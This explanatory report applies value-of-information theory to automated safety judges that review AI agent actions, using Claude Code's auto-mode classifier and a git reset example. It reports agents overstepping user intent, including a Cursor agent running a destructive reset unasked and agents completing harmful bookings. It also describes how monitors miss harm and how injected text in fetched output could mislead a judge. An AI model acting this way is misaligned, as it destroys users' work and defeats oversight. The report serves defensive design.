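# When an automated safety judge should look for missing facts before ruling: the value of information

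## The judge, the missing fact and the choice to look before ruling

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files, send messages and make payments on a user's behalf. Some of these actions do irreversible damage, so developers often add a second model, called a safety judge, that reviews each proposed action before it runs and either allows or blocks it. Some judges can rule only on the information they receive, while others can look something up first. Value-of-information analysis, a part of decision theory, is the standard method for working out when looking something up is worthwhile, and it also applies to safety judges, with one important complication.

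### What a judge receives and how it errs

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a judge of this kind. In manual mode, the agent asks the user to approve most commands. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests and over time stop paying close attention to them. In auto mode, the judge is a classifier that decides on approvals instead of the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, this mode is the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026.

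The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, meaning the bare commands. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad ruling. It also removes tool outputs, because hostile text tends to enter a session through them. The classifier can therefore read every command the agent has run, but not the results.

Judges for other settings receive different information. In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) built a judge for agents that operate a phone. The judge receives the user's request, the current screen, the proposed action, up to three earlier steps and a running record of the task. It does not have access to the agent's prompt or internal reasoning.

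A judge can err by allowing a harmful action (a miss) or by blocking a harmless one (a false alarm). Anthropic measured both error rates for auto mode's classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The classifier allowed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. The miss rate comes from a small sample, because such cases are available only when an agent attempts something dangerous in a real session and someone records it.

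To work out how many misses a judge will make in a day, you need the base rate as well as these two rates. The base rate is the share of harmful actions among all proposed actions of a given kind. If harmful proposals are rare, even a judge with a poor miss rate lets few harmful actions through, and most of its blocks may be false alarms.

### A command that is harmless or destructive

Git is a widely used program for keeping the history of a software project. A developer saves a snapshot of the files, called a commit, and can return to it later. Until the next commit, new edits exist only in the working files. The command `git reset --hard` moves the current branch to a chosen commit and makes the working files match it. Git's *Reset Demystified* describes this as one of the very few cases in which Git destroys data, because the command overwrites files without checking them for changes.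 The developer can still recover committed versions of a file through the reflog, Git's log of where each branch has pointed, but uncommitted edits are lost. According to Git's manual page, the command deletes untracked files, which nobody has added to Git, only where they stand in the way of a tracked file.

So the same command is harmless in a repository with no uncommitted changes but destroys work in one that has them. Another command, `git status`, lists any uncommitted changes.

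Users have reported such losses. In a forum post titled *I asked it a git question, it ran `git reset --hard origin/main`*, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, described asking only for the syntax of a git command. According to this single, unverified account, the agent then ran the reset unasked and wiped out hours of work. In another thread, *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, someone who appears to be on Cursor's staff explained that with the Auto-Run setting on, the agent can run destructive git commands without asking, and that git usually cannot recover the lost work.

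A safety judge now reviews the command before it runs. Two developers, Anna and Ben, each ask the agent to bring their branch back in line with main. In both sessions, the agent makes the same few tool calls and then proposes `git reset --hard origin/main`. Anna has committed all her work, but Ben has changed four files by hand in his editor and committed none of the changes. No tool call records his edits because he didn't make them through the agent. A judge that receives only user messages and tool calls therefore receives identical text in both sessions, although it should allow the command for Anna and block it for Ben. It will give both the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them. Adding randomness does not help, since the judge would then block both with the same probability.

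Without the missing fact, the judge can use only the base rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 such proposals would destroy work. A judge that always allows them makes 10 misses, one that always blocks them raises 90 false alarms, and one that blocks half at random makes about 5 misses and raises about 45 false alarms. The best policy depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, but none of them removes both errors. A more capable model may do somewhat better by picking up clues, such as a remark earlier in the session that the user was halfway through a change, which give it a base rate for a narrower class of cases. Once it has used all the clues, greater capability can't reduce the remaining error.

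### Missing facts and missing reasoning

A judge can also fail when it has every relevant fact. It might receive the list of Ben's four modified files and allow the reset anyway, or overlook that a script the agent wrote ten steps earlier contains the reset. More thought or a stronger model can help in these cases, but a fetch (any step that obtains a missing fact before the verdict) would not. Missing facts and poor reasoning produce the same wrong verdicts but need different remedies, so it matters that experiments can distinguish them.

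Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, tested the same language model as a judge with and without the deciding fact. They used 24 scenarios, each with one version in which the proposed action is correct and another in which the same action is harmful. In one scenario, a process is writing heavily to the disk of a production server, and the proposed action is to log the event and wait for a colleague. This is sensible in the first version, where a scheduled compression job would explain the activity. In the second, waiting is harmful because a monitor shows the process overwriting files with scrambled content, more than 4,000 of them in 90 seconds. When the model was given only the action and a fixed company policy, it caught none of the 24 harmful actions and wrongly flagged 6 of the 24 correct ones. When it was also given the state of the system, it caught all 24 harmful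 actions and flagged no correct ones.

That result probably overstates what a judge would gain in practice. The set is small and hand-made, and the harmful actions are omissions that look like caution, which is about the hardest case for a judge that reads only the action. Choi and Kwon treat the perfect score as an upper bound. The judge also received the decisive reading without having to find it among other material.

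Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, found the same limit in different tasks. These are ordinary bookings in which two facts on separate pages together make the booking harmful. In one task, one page gives the temperature of a hot tub as 40 °C, and another records that the client is 22 weeks pregnant and has been advised to avoid water above 38 °C. In the harmless version, the water is at 32 °C. With all the pages in view, the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash separated harmful from harmless versions with a score between 0.88 and 0.92, where 0 means no separation. With only one of the two decisive pages, its average score was 0.00.

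The same benchmark shows that finding a fact can be of little value if the model does not use it. When Zhou and colleagues had models make the bookings as agents, the models opened the decisive page in at least 99.3% of the runs where the task led through it. The open-weight and flagship models still completed the harmful booking in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. Five proprietary configurations completed it in at most 3.6%, three of them partly because they also left harmless bookings unfinished. These models were acting as agents with a task to finish. When the researchers instead asked models about the same screens, the models flagged the harm.

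Models acting as judges do better than that, but are far from perfect. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 pairs of situations that share a task, a history and a proposed action but differ in one visible fact, such as whether a policy permits an upload. A perfect judge would block every unsafe half and no safe half, a difference of 100 percentage points between the two block rates. The six models tested reached differences of 52.8 to 73.2 points. They did best where the deciding fact was an explicit rule (83.7 to 94.5 points) and worst where it concerned scope or consent (31.0 to 46.8 points). Some of the shortfall may come from flawed pairs, since two human checkers both accepted the unsafe half as clearly unsafe in only 107 of 120 sampled cases, but the other 13 are too few to account for most of it. Fetching more information would not have helped these judges, because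 the deciding fact was already visible.

Both shortages occur in auto mode. The classifier first runs a fast yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. A slower second stage then rereads the same input for any action the filter flagged, reasoning step by step. Anthropic reports that the second stage cuts false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raises misses from 6.6% to 17%. Misses could not fall, because the second stage can release flagged actions but never reviews those the filter passed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misread the user's consent, for example by taking "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a set of changes put up for review) as permission to overwrite the project's history. The classifier had the user's words, so this is a failure of reasoning. Anthropic's other example is a job called "abc123". If the user never named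 that job, the classifier cannot tell from the transcript whether the agent found the name in a query result or made it up, however long it reasons.

Li and Zhao (2026) argue from cases like this in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*. Whether a command to delete user 7731 is harmful depends on what authority the user granted and where the instruction came from, and the text of the command contains neither. They conclude that training cannot put this kind of safety into a model's weights, and that a mechanism outside the model, with a record of the granted authority, must enforce it. Their premise is right for a judge that receives only the action, but it does not show that a judge must be limited to the action. Their remedy supplies the missing fact at the moment of decision, and a judge that can fetch the record of granted authority has the same fact.

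*Owner-Harm* (2026) reaches a similar diagnosis from emails to outside addresses, which are harmful or harmless depending on whom the system's owner trusts. It attributes the failures of generic defences to missing information, not to difficulty in understanding the cases. Anyone designing a fetch should also note its finding that giving a defence the user's goal as text was not enough, because the defence also had to be able to compare the goal with the action.

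### Allow, block or fetch

A judge that lacks a fact can allow the action, block it, or fetch the fact first. Blocking whenever a fact is missing would keep interrupting legitimate tasks. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a money transfer on a phone, where the agent looked up the recipient's number in a chat several steps earlier and the current screen alone cannot show whether the recipient is the right one. Their solution is for the judge to carry important facts forward in its running record. That works for facts the agent came across along the way, but the agent never came across Ben's edits.

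For the git command, the judge could fetch information from three places. It could read the environment by running `git status`, search logs such as the shell history for signs of edits since the last commit, or ask the user. The output of `git status` would show that Ben has changed four files, but not whether he wants to keep them, since developers sometimes run a hard reset to throw away a failed attempt. Only Ben can settle that, and he may not be available to answer.

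Every fetch makes the agent wait and uses computation or a person's attention. It can also expose the judge to prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content a model reads so that the model will follow them. For example, the output of `git status` includes file names, and anyone who can add a file to the repository can put instructions in its name. Anthropic keeps tool outputs away from its classifier for this reason and accepts cases like job abc123 as a consequence.

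The judge should therefore fetch a missing fact when the expected reduction in harm outweighs the delay, the resources the fetch uses and the added risk of attack. This harm includes the effects of false alarms as well as misses. A fetch can reduce it only if at least one possible answer would change the verdict. If the judge would block the reset whatever `git status` showed, running the command would not help.

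Statisticians and engineers worked out the general form of this question in the 1960s. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer of Harvard Business School showed how to value a sample before buying it, based on how much it can be expected to improve the decision that follows. Ronald Howard gave the idea its usual name in *Information Value Theory* (1966). He imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal an uncertain quantity exactly, and asked how much a firm bidding for a contract should pay to consult one. That amount is the most any real source on the same matter could be worth, since none can do better than a clairvoyant. In the standard theory, free information never has negative value, because the decision maker can ignore it. But a judge that is a language model may be unable to ignore a planted instruction once it has read it, so fetching information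 can leave the judge worse off than ruling without looking.

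## How to calculate what a fact is worth

The value of a missing fact depends on how likely the proposed action is to be harmful and how bad each kind of error would be. From these, a judge can calculate the expected loss (the average over many such cases) of ruling immediately and compare it with the expected loss of fetching the fact first. The standard calculation assumes that nobody has forged the evidence or hidden instructions in it. It also takes the probability and the losses as given, although a language model judge would have to estimate them.

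### The verdict without a fetch

Let p be the judge's probability that the action is harmful, L the loss from a miss and B the loss from a false alarm. If the judge allows the action, its expected loss is pL. If it blocks, its expected loss is (1 − p)B, because blocking is a mistake only when the action is harmless. Blocking is the better verdict when pL is greater than (1 − p)B, which is the case when

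p > B / (B + L)

This threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the judge should block when harm is more likely than not. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the judge should block when the probability of harm is above about 1%.

For `git reset --hard origin/main`, we can measure both losses in minutes of a developer's work. Suppose a miss destroys 500 minutes of work, a little over a working day, and a false alarm takes 5 minutes of the developer's time to notice the block, look at the repository and run the command by hand. Suppose also that the base rate is now 2%, so 20 of every 1,000 such proposals would destroy work the user wants to keep. These figures are invented, like the earlier 10 in 100.

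The threshold is then 5/505, or 0.99%. Since 2% is above it, the judge should block. The expected loss from blocking is 0.98 × 5 = 4.9 minutes per proposal, compared with 0.02 × 500 = 10 minutes from allowing. Blocking needlessly interrupts 49 of every 50 developers, including Anna, who has committed everything. It is still the better policy because a single miss loses as much time as 100 false alarms.

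Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* states it using four utilities, one for each combination of treating or not treating a patient who has or doesn't have the disease. Only the differences between these utilities matter. For the judge, L is the extra loss from allowing a harmful action instead of blocking it, and B is the extra loss from blocking a harmless action instead of allowing it. If a correct block also takes up 5 minutes of Ben's time and losing his edits would take up 505, L is still 500.

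### The most that any fetch can be worth

Howard's clairvoyant could tell the judge whether a given reset would destroy wanted work. The judge would then allow every harmless reset and block every harmful one, and its loss would fall to zero. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is therefore the entire expected loss of the better verdict without a fetch:

EVPI = min(pL, (1 − p)B)

For the reset this is the smaller of 10 and 4.9, so perfect information is worth 4.9 minutes. If a fetch would take longer than that, the judge can reject it without knowing how accurate it is.

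When p is close to zero, the judge allows the action and is almost always right, so perfect information is worth little. Its value rises with p as the judge lets more harm through. Above the threshold, the judge blocks the action instead, and the value falls as p rises because fewer of the blocks are mistakes. Perfect information is worth most at the threshold, where allowing and blocking are equally bad, and its value there is BL/(B + L). In the example, this maximum is 4.95 minutes, and it occurs when the judge is 99% sure that the action is harmless.

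### A fetch that sometimes errs

`git status` gives imperfect information. It may list modified files that the user is happy to lose, and Ben may save another edit between the check and the reset. Two rates describe how reliable such a fetch is. Its sensitivity, s, is the chance that it indicates danger when the action is harmful. Its specificity, q, is the chance that it indicates no danger when the action is harmless. Suppose s is 0.95 and q is 0.90. Over 1,000 proposals, 20 of them harmful, the results would be as follows, with losses in minutes.

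| Result of the fetch | Harmful | Harmless | Probability of harm | Loss if the judge allows all | Loss if the judge blocks all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 19 | 98 | 16.2% | 9,500 | 490 |
| No danger | 1 | 882 | 0.11% | 500 | 4,410 |
| Both together | 20 | 980 | 2% | 10,000 | 4,900 |

The probabilities of harm come from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. After a report of danger, the probability is

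ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − q)) = 0.019 / 0.117 = 16.2%

and after a report of no danger it is

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)q) = 0.001 / 0.883 = 0.11%

A report of danger still leaves the action more likely harmless than harmful. But 16.2% is far above the threshold of 0.99%, so the judge should block, and 0.11% is below it, so after the other report the judge should allow. Choosing the cheaper verdict in each row gives a loss of 490 + 500 = 990 minutes over the 1,000 proposals, or 0.99 minutes each. In general, a judge that follows the fetch has an expected loss of

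p(1 − s)L + (1 − p)(1 − q)B

where the first term is the cost of the remaining misses and the second is the cost of the remaining false alarms. Without the fetch the loss was 4.9 minutes, so the fetch is worth 3.91 minutes, about four-fifths of what the clairvoyant would be worth. Decision analysts call this quantity the expected value of sample information, after the samples that Raiffa and Schlaifer valued.

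The gain comes entirely from fewer false alarms. A judge that blocks every reset makes no misses and 980 false alarms per 1,000 proposals. With the fetch, it makes one miss and 98 false alarms. When a judge would otherwise block, an imperfect fetch therefore lets through slightly more harm in exchange for far fewer false alarms, which is well worth it here. If the judge would otherwise allow, the same fetch prevents misses but adds some false alarms.

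### When the fetch is worth its cost

Let c be the cost of the fetch, in the same minutes. Compared with allowing at once, fetching catches a share s of the harmful actions but adds false alarms and costs c. It is better when

psL > (1 − p)(1 − q)B + c

Compared with blocking at once, fetching frees a share q of the harmless actions but lets some harmful ones through. It is better when

(1 − p)qB > p(1 − s)L + c

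Solving each inequality for p gives the two fetch thresholds:

lower threshold = ((1 − q)B + c) / (sL + (1 − q)B)

upper threshold = (qB − c) / ((1 − s)L + qB)

The judge should allow the action without fetching the fact if p is below the lower threshold, and block it without fetching if p is above the upper one. If p is between the two, it should fetch the fact and follow the result. If the fetch takes one minute, the thresholds for the reset are 1.5/475.5, or 0.3%, and 3.5/29.5, or 11.9%. The base rate of 2% lies between them, and the fetch saves a net 2.91 minutes per proposal. The next table gives the same calculation for other values of p.

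| Probability of harm (p) | Better verdict without a fetch | EVPI, in minutes | Value of this fetch | Value minus a cost of 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Allow | 0.25 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.5% | Allow | 2.5 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.99% | Either | 4.95 | 4.21 | 3.21 |
| 2% | Block | 4.9 | 3.91 | 2.91 |
| 10% | Block | 4.5 | 1.55 | 0.55 |
| 50% | Block | 2.5 | 0 | −1 |

As c rises, the two thresholds move towards each other, and they meet when c equals (s + q − 1)BL/(B + L), which is 4.2 minutes in the example. If c is higher than that, a fetch of this accuracy is not worth making at any value of p.

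The rule comes from medicine. Pauker and Kassirer derived it in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) for a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. They called the lower value the "testing" threshold and the upper the "test-treatment" threshold. The disease corresponds to the harmful action, withholding treatment to allowing, and treating to blocking. Treating a healthy patient exposes them to side effects without benefit, just as blocking Anna's reset interrupts her needlessly.

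*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives both thresholds in the same form. It defines a test's net benefit as the value of information minus the money spent and any injury from an invasive test. A doctor choosing one test from several should take the one with the highest net benefit, provided that this is not negative. A judge can compare `git status`, a search of the shell history and a question to the user in the same way, even if they differ in accuracy and drawbacks.

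When a fetch is free, the judge can use odds as a shortcut. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* points out that both clinical thresholds follow from the single treatment threshold and the test's likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the factor by which a result multiplies the odds of disease. For the reset, a report of danger multiplies the odds of harm by s/(1 − q), or 9.5, and a report of no danger divides them by q/(1 − s), or 18. The judge switches from allowing to blocking at odds of 1 to 100. A report of danger can therefore change an approval to a block only if the odds were already at least 1 to 950, and a report of no danger can change a block to an approval only if they were at most 18 to 100. If the probability of harm is outside this range, about 0.1% to 15%, the fetch can't change the ruling and is worth nothing even if free.

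An imperfect fetch can lose all its value when the stakes are very high, because a larger L lowers the probability of harm at which the judge should block. Perfect information never loses value in this way. If L, the loss from a miss, were 5,000 minutes instead of 500, the threshold would fall to 0.1%. A report of no danger leaves the probability of harm at 0.11%, so the judge should block after either result and the fetch would be worth nothing. At a base rate of 2%, this happens once L exceeds 4,410 minutes. A fetch that is good enough for a day's edits may therefore be useless for a production database, where only a more sensitive one could justify allowing the action.

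Medicine also gives some reason for caution about the inputs. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, the threshold for treating without a further test varies with how ill the patient is and how much weight doctors and patients give to each risk. Researchers first described the threshold model in 1975 and have tried several times to measure the threshold, but they still do not agree on the best method. Developers who assign L and B to a shell command have much less data than doctors do. However, large errors in p need not change the verdict to fetch. If fetching takes one minute, the verdict is the same for any p from 0.3% to 11.9%, a more than 30-fold range.

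### Information that changes nothing

At p = 50%, the fetch in the table is worth nothing. A report of danger raises the probability of harm to 90%, and a report of no danger lowers it to 5.3%, which is still above the 0.99% threshold for blocking, so the judge should block in either case. The fetch is also worth nothing if p is 0.05%, perhaps because the user has just asked the agent to throw away a failed experiment. A report of danger then raises the probability more than ninefold, but only to 0.47%, so the judge should still allow the action.

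An obvious alternative to value of information is to fetch whenever the judge is very uncertain. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and which information theorists express in bits. It is zero when the answer is certain and reaches its maximum of one bit at p = 50%. One can then rate a fetch by how much entropy it removes on average. Measured like this, the fetch for the reset removes 0.62 bits at p = 50% and only 0.055 bits at p = 2%. Yet it is worth nothing at 50% and 3.91 minutes at 2%. A judge that ranked fetches by entropy would prefer the useless one by a factor of eleven.

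The two measures disagree because entropy doesn't depend on losses. A move from 90% to 50% changes entropy a lot, although the judge would block at both values. A move from 2% to 0.11% changes it only slightly, although the verdict changes. If a miss meant a loss of 5 minutes instead of 500, entropy would stay the same, but the threshold would be 50%, the judge would allow the reset after either report, and the fetch would have no value. A judge that looks things up when it feels unsure is following something like the entropy rule, and it will tend not to look up facts about actions that are probably safe but would be disastrous if they were not.

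A judge can instead check whether any possible result of the fetch would change its verdict. For this, it doesn't need to estimate the time or other resources the fetch would take, and it often doesn't need exact probabilities either.

However, reducing a detailed result to "danger" or "no danger" can make a useful fetch look useless. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that the clinical thresholds assume a test with one fixed sensitivity and specificity, while many real tests return a number or a grade. The best cutoff between positive and negative results on these tests depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Treating this cutoff as fixed leads doctors to test too little.

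`git status` also lists the files, so its output contains more than a yes or no. Suppose the judge has been counting a few trivial changes as "no danger", and that an empty list appears in 60% of harmless cases but only 0.1% of harmful ones. Even at p = 50%, an empty list would lower the probability of harm to 0.17%, and the judge could allow the reset. Allowing it only when the list is empty would save an average of 1.25 minutes per proposal, whereas the same fetch was worth nothing under the fixed yes-or-no division. A judge that can read the full output should therefore base its verdict on all of it, and a developer who measures only one pair of error rates will underestimate the fetch's value.

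### When free information cannot hurt

None of the values in the table is negative before the cost is subtracted. In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), the statistician I. J. Good proved that this holds generally. If evidence is free, a decision maker who maximises expected utility never does worse, in expectation, by looking at it before choosing, and does better if the evidence might change the choice. Frank Ramsey had sketched the theorem in unpublished notes in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds an early version in a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

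The proof uses only the table of 1,000 proposals. Without the fetch, the judge must choose a single verdict for both rows, so it compares the column totals of 10,000 and 4,900. With the fetch, it can choose the verdict with the lower loss in each row. It could still choose the same verdict in both rows and get one of the old totals, so the choice cannot make it worse off. In symbols, with r for a result and v for a verdict, the loss after looking is Σᵣ minᵥ of the entries in the table, which is never greater than the loss without looking, minᵥ Σᵣ of the same entries.

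Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that can either impose one tax regime on the whole United States or choose the best regime for each state. The second policy produces at least as much income in every state, so it produces at least as much overall.

"Free" is a strong condition because, as Ahmed and Salow point out, it means that getting the information takes no time and forgoes no opportunities, as well as costing no money. The theorem also depends on how the decision maker and the source behave. Skyrms makes several of these hidden conditions explicit in *The Value of Knowledge*.

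Looking for a fact must not change the thing that matters. Skyrms gives an example from an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry, and when asked if he is sure it is dry, he says he lit it a little while ago to check. Reading `git status` doesn't change Ben's edits, but running an unknown script to find out whether it deletes files could delete them.

The decision maker must also revise its probabilities correctly and then act on them. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, so the prisoner has good reason not to run the experiment. A prompt injection in the fetched text could have a similar effect on a judge. Skyrms also describes a compulsive loser, who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then picks the worst option. Some models in Zhou and colleagues'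 booking tasks had a milder form of this problem, since they opened the decisive page and still completed the harmful booking.

The judge must also estimate the source's reliability correctly. Good's theorem concerns expected loss calculated from the decision maker's own probabilities, and Ahmed and Salow stress that it does not guarantee a better actual outcome. Suppose the judge assumes that its fetch catches 95% of harmful resets when it really catches 50%. The judge will allow the action after every report of no danger. Its true expected loss is then 0.02 × 0.5 × 500 = 5 minutes from misses plus 0.49 from false alarms, or 5.49 minutes in total, compared with 4.9 if it had blocked without a fetch. At the base rate of 2%, following the fetch leads to a higher expected loss than blocking whenever the fetch's true sensitivity is below about 56%. A judge that knew the true sensitivity was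 50% would calculate a 1.1% probability of harm after a report of no danger, which is above the threshold, and would rightly continue to block.

### Exceptions in other theories of choice

Some philosophers reject parts of the theory of probability and choice on which Good relied, and in their theories free evidence can be unwelcome. Some of them work with imprecise probabilities, so a judge might be able to say only that p is between 0.5% and 5%, a range that includes the threshold. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld found cases in which such a decision maker would turn down free evidence. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that Good's theorem does not hold under the plausible existing rules for choosing with imprecise probabilities. The simple formulas for the judge avoid this problem by requiring a single value of p, which is a limitation where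 data are scarce.

Another exception concerns attitudes to risk. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, a rational person may give extra weight to the worst outcomes, beyond what their utilities already include. Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, argues that it can then be rational to decline evidence, because the gains from good evidence do not always make up for the risk of misleading evidence. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, explain the calculation, which starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If x is that probability, the function x² is their main example of a cautious attitude, while x gives ordinary expected utility.

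In the reset example, the worst outcome with the fetch is a loss of 500 minutes. The judge has a 99.9% chance of losing no more than 5 minutes and a 90.1% chance of losing nothing. The ordinary calculation gives an expected loss of 500 − 0.999 × 495 − 0.901 × 5 = 0.99 minutes, as before. A moderately cautious judge might square the two probabilities, which gives a risk-weighted loss of 1.93. That is still far better than the 5.00 for always blocking, so it would fetch. A judge that raised the probabilities to the sixth power would get 5.29 and refuse to look, even if looking took no time. But if it did look and found no danger, it would rate allowing at 3.39 and blocking at 5.00, so it would allow the action. It refuses the information because finding no danger would lead it to take a risk that it now rejects.

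That is an extreme attitude to risk, and a developer especially worried about lost work would more naturally raise L. But the example suggests a remedy, which Ye develops in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*. Looking makes more plans available, such as "allow if the list is empty, otherwise block", and takes none away, since "block whatever the list shows" remains possible. According to Ye, more evidence is therefore always at least as good as less for anyone who is certain to follow the plan that was best before looking. This result covers Buchak's theory as well as the standard one. For a safety judge, a developer could try to secure that commitment by writing, before the fetch, ordinary code that maps each result to a verdict, so that the model does not choose again after reading the result.

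## Delay and cost, and which actions should get a fetch

The examples so far have assumed a fixed cost of one minute for each fetch. In practice, the cost c has three main parts: the delay before the action runs, the computation the fetch uses, and other work that cannot go ahead in the meantime. All three may be small for a single action, but an agent can take thousands of actions in a session, so a developer has to decide which actions should get a fetch.

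### What goes into the cost

How much a delay matters depends on whether someone is waiting. If Ben is watching the agent, a five-second fetch takes five seconds of his time. If the agent works overnight, the same delay doesn't affect him unless the run fails to finish by morning. Anthropic gives the example of Nuro, a developer of self-driving vehicles, whose research agents work overnight and deliver finished changes in the morning.

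Computation adds to this cost even when nobody is waiting. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, in the Claude Code documentation, each classifier check sends a portion of the transcript along with the proposed action and adds a round trip before the action runs. Separate classifier calls count towards the bill for enterprise customers and accounts that pay for API use. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for these calls, which lowers c for the user, but Anthropic still pays for the computation. In newer versions, Anthropic's server can check actions as part of the session's ordinary model requests, without separate calls.

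These checks can account for much of an agent's usage. In the forum thread *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, posted a month's figures showing 12,092 turns, with far more from the model that reviews the agent's actions than from the models the user had chosen. This is one unexplained case, but developers have worked to make repeated checks more efficient. *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex used to resend the whole conversation for each follow-up review. Since April 2026 it has usually sent only what was added after the last review, typically fewer than ten items in a session that may contain 200.

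Waiting also delays whatever depends on the action, and people respond by weakening the check. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that frequent approval requests drive Codex users to a mode with no enforced limits, or to rules that allow whole families of commands. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with `python`. Even an accurate fetch can therefore increase misses if it is slow, because some users will switch the judge off.

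Sometimes the delay does harm directly. In Choi and Kwon's server scenario, a process scrambles more than 4,000 files in 90 seconds. Suppose an agent proposes to kill the process, and the judge wants to check first that it isn't the scheduled compression job. If the process is hostile, it will scramble about 220 more files during a five-second fetch, and more than 5,000 during a two-minute wait for a colleague. Let h be the loss per minute of delay when the action is needed, and t the length of the fetch in minutes. The judge should add (1 − p)ht to c, since 1 − p is the probability that killing the process is right. For an urgent action this term can exceed c, and the judge may have to rule without looking.

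### A first test that needs no fetch

If a judge made a five-second fetch before each of 10,000 actions, one after another, the fetches would take 13.9 hours. Fetching before only 720 of them would take an hour. The judge can save this time by screening, which means quickly deciding which actions might be worth a fetch.

The judge can skip any fetch whose delay exceeds the expected value of perfect information, min(pL, (1 − p)B). A rough p for the kind of action is enough for this test. The table applies the test to a fetch that takes five seconds, or 0.083 minutes. The probabilities and losses are invented, and the losses are in minutes.

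| Proposed action | p | L | B | Most a fetch can be worth | Can a 5-second fetch pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the project's code formatter | 0.1% | 10 | 2 | 0.01 | No, allow at once |
| Install a package the project already lists | 0.1% | 60 | 5 | 0.06 | No, allow at once |
| `git reset --hard origin/main` | 2% | 500 | 5 | 4.9 | Possibly |
| Post an internal report on a public site | 99% | 10,000 | 5 | 0.05 | No, block at once |

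The judge can often rule out a fetch without knowing p, the probability of harm. Perfect information is worth at most BL/(B + L), which is always less than the smaller of the two losses. So if the fetch's delay and expense outweigh the loss from either a miss or a false alarm, the fetch isn't worthwhile at any p.

This makes the time lost to a false alarm important. In auto mode, a blocked agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task, so a false alarm typically leads to one retry. If that takes half a minute instead of the 5 minutes assumed for the reset, perfect information is worth at most 0.49 minutes at a base rate of 2%. A one-minute fetch is then not worthwhile, but a five-second one may be.

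A fetch can pass the screen without being worthwhile. For a one-minute fetch before the reset, the screen rejects only probabilities below 0.2% or above 80%, whereas the exact thresholds were 0.3% and 11.9%. The screen should still lean towards fetching, because wrongly letting a harmful reset through loses 500 minutes, as much time as 6,000 unnecessary five-second fetches.

### Auto mode's tiers and its second look

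Auto mode screens actions in three tiers. The first covers tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, together with commands the user has already allowed. The second covers edits to files inside the project. Claude Code allows actions in these two tiers without running the classifier. Everything else goes to the classifier as the third tier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

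Anthropic justifies the second tier on the grounds that the user can review edits in version control. In this report's terms, that makes L small. The argument covers committed work, but Git has no copy of edits like Ben's, so a developer who relies on the argument should ask what else would preserve them. The current documentation also makes exceptions for sensitive files inside the project. For example, writes to the `.git` folder go to the classifier.

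Within the third tier, the classifier's fast filter screens actions a second time, and only those it flags go on to step-by-step reasoning. In Anthropic's test of March 2026, the filter flagged about 850 of the 10,000 real tool calls, so the classifier did not have to reason about more than 9,000 of them. The reasoning stage cut the false alarms to about 40, but among the 52 real cases of overstepping, it let through about five that the filter had caught. In a separate set of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, the miss rate rose from 1.8% after the filter to 5.7% after the reasoning stage.

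Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the base rate of harmful actions. If a false alarm wastes 5 minutes and a miss wastes 500, as in the reset example, the second stage avoids about 810 false alarms, or 4,050 minutes, for every 10,000 harmless actions. But it also raises the miss rate by 10.4 percentage points, which wastes an average of 52 minutes for every harmful action. Ignoring computation, the second stage therefore saves time overall if there are fewer than about 78 harmful actions for every 10,000 harmless ones. If a false alarm wastes only half a minute, that threshold falls to about 8. These estimates are rough, because the error rates are averages over very different actions and 52 cases is a small sample. But they suggest that a second stage that helps on ordinary traffic could do damage on a class of commands that is often harmful.

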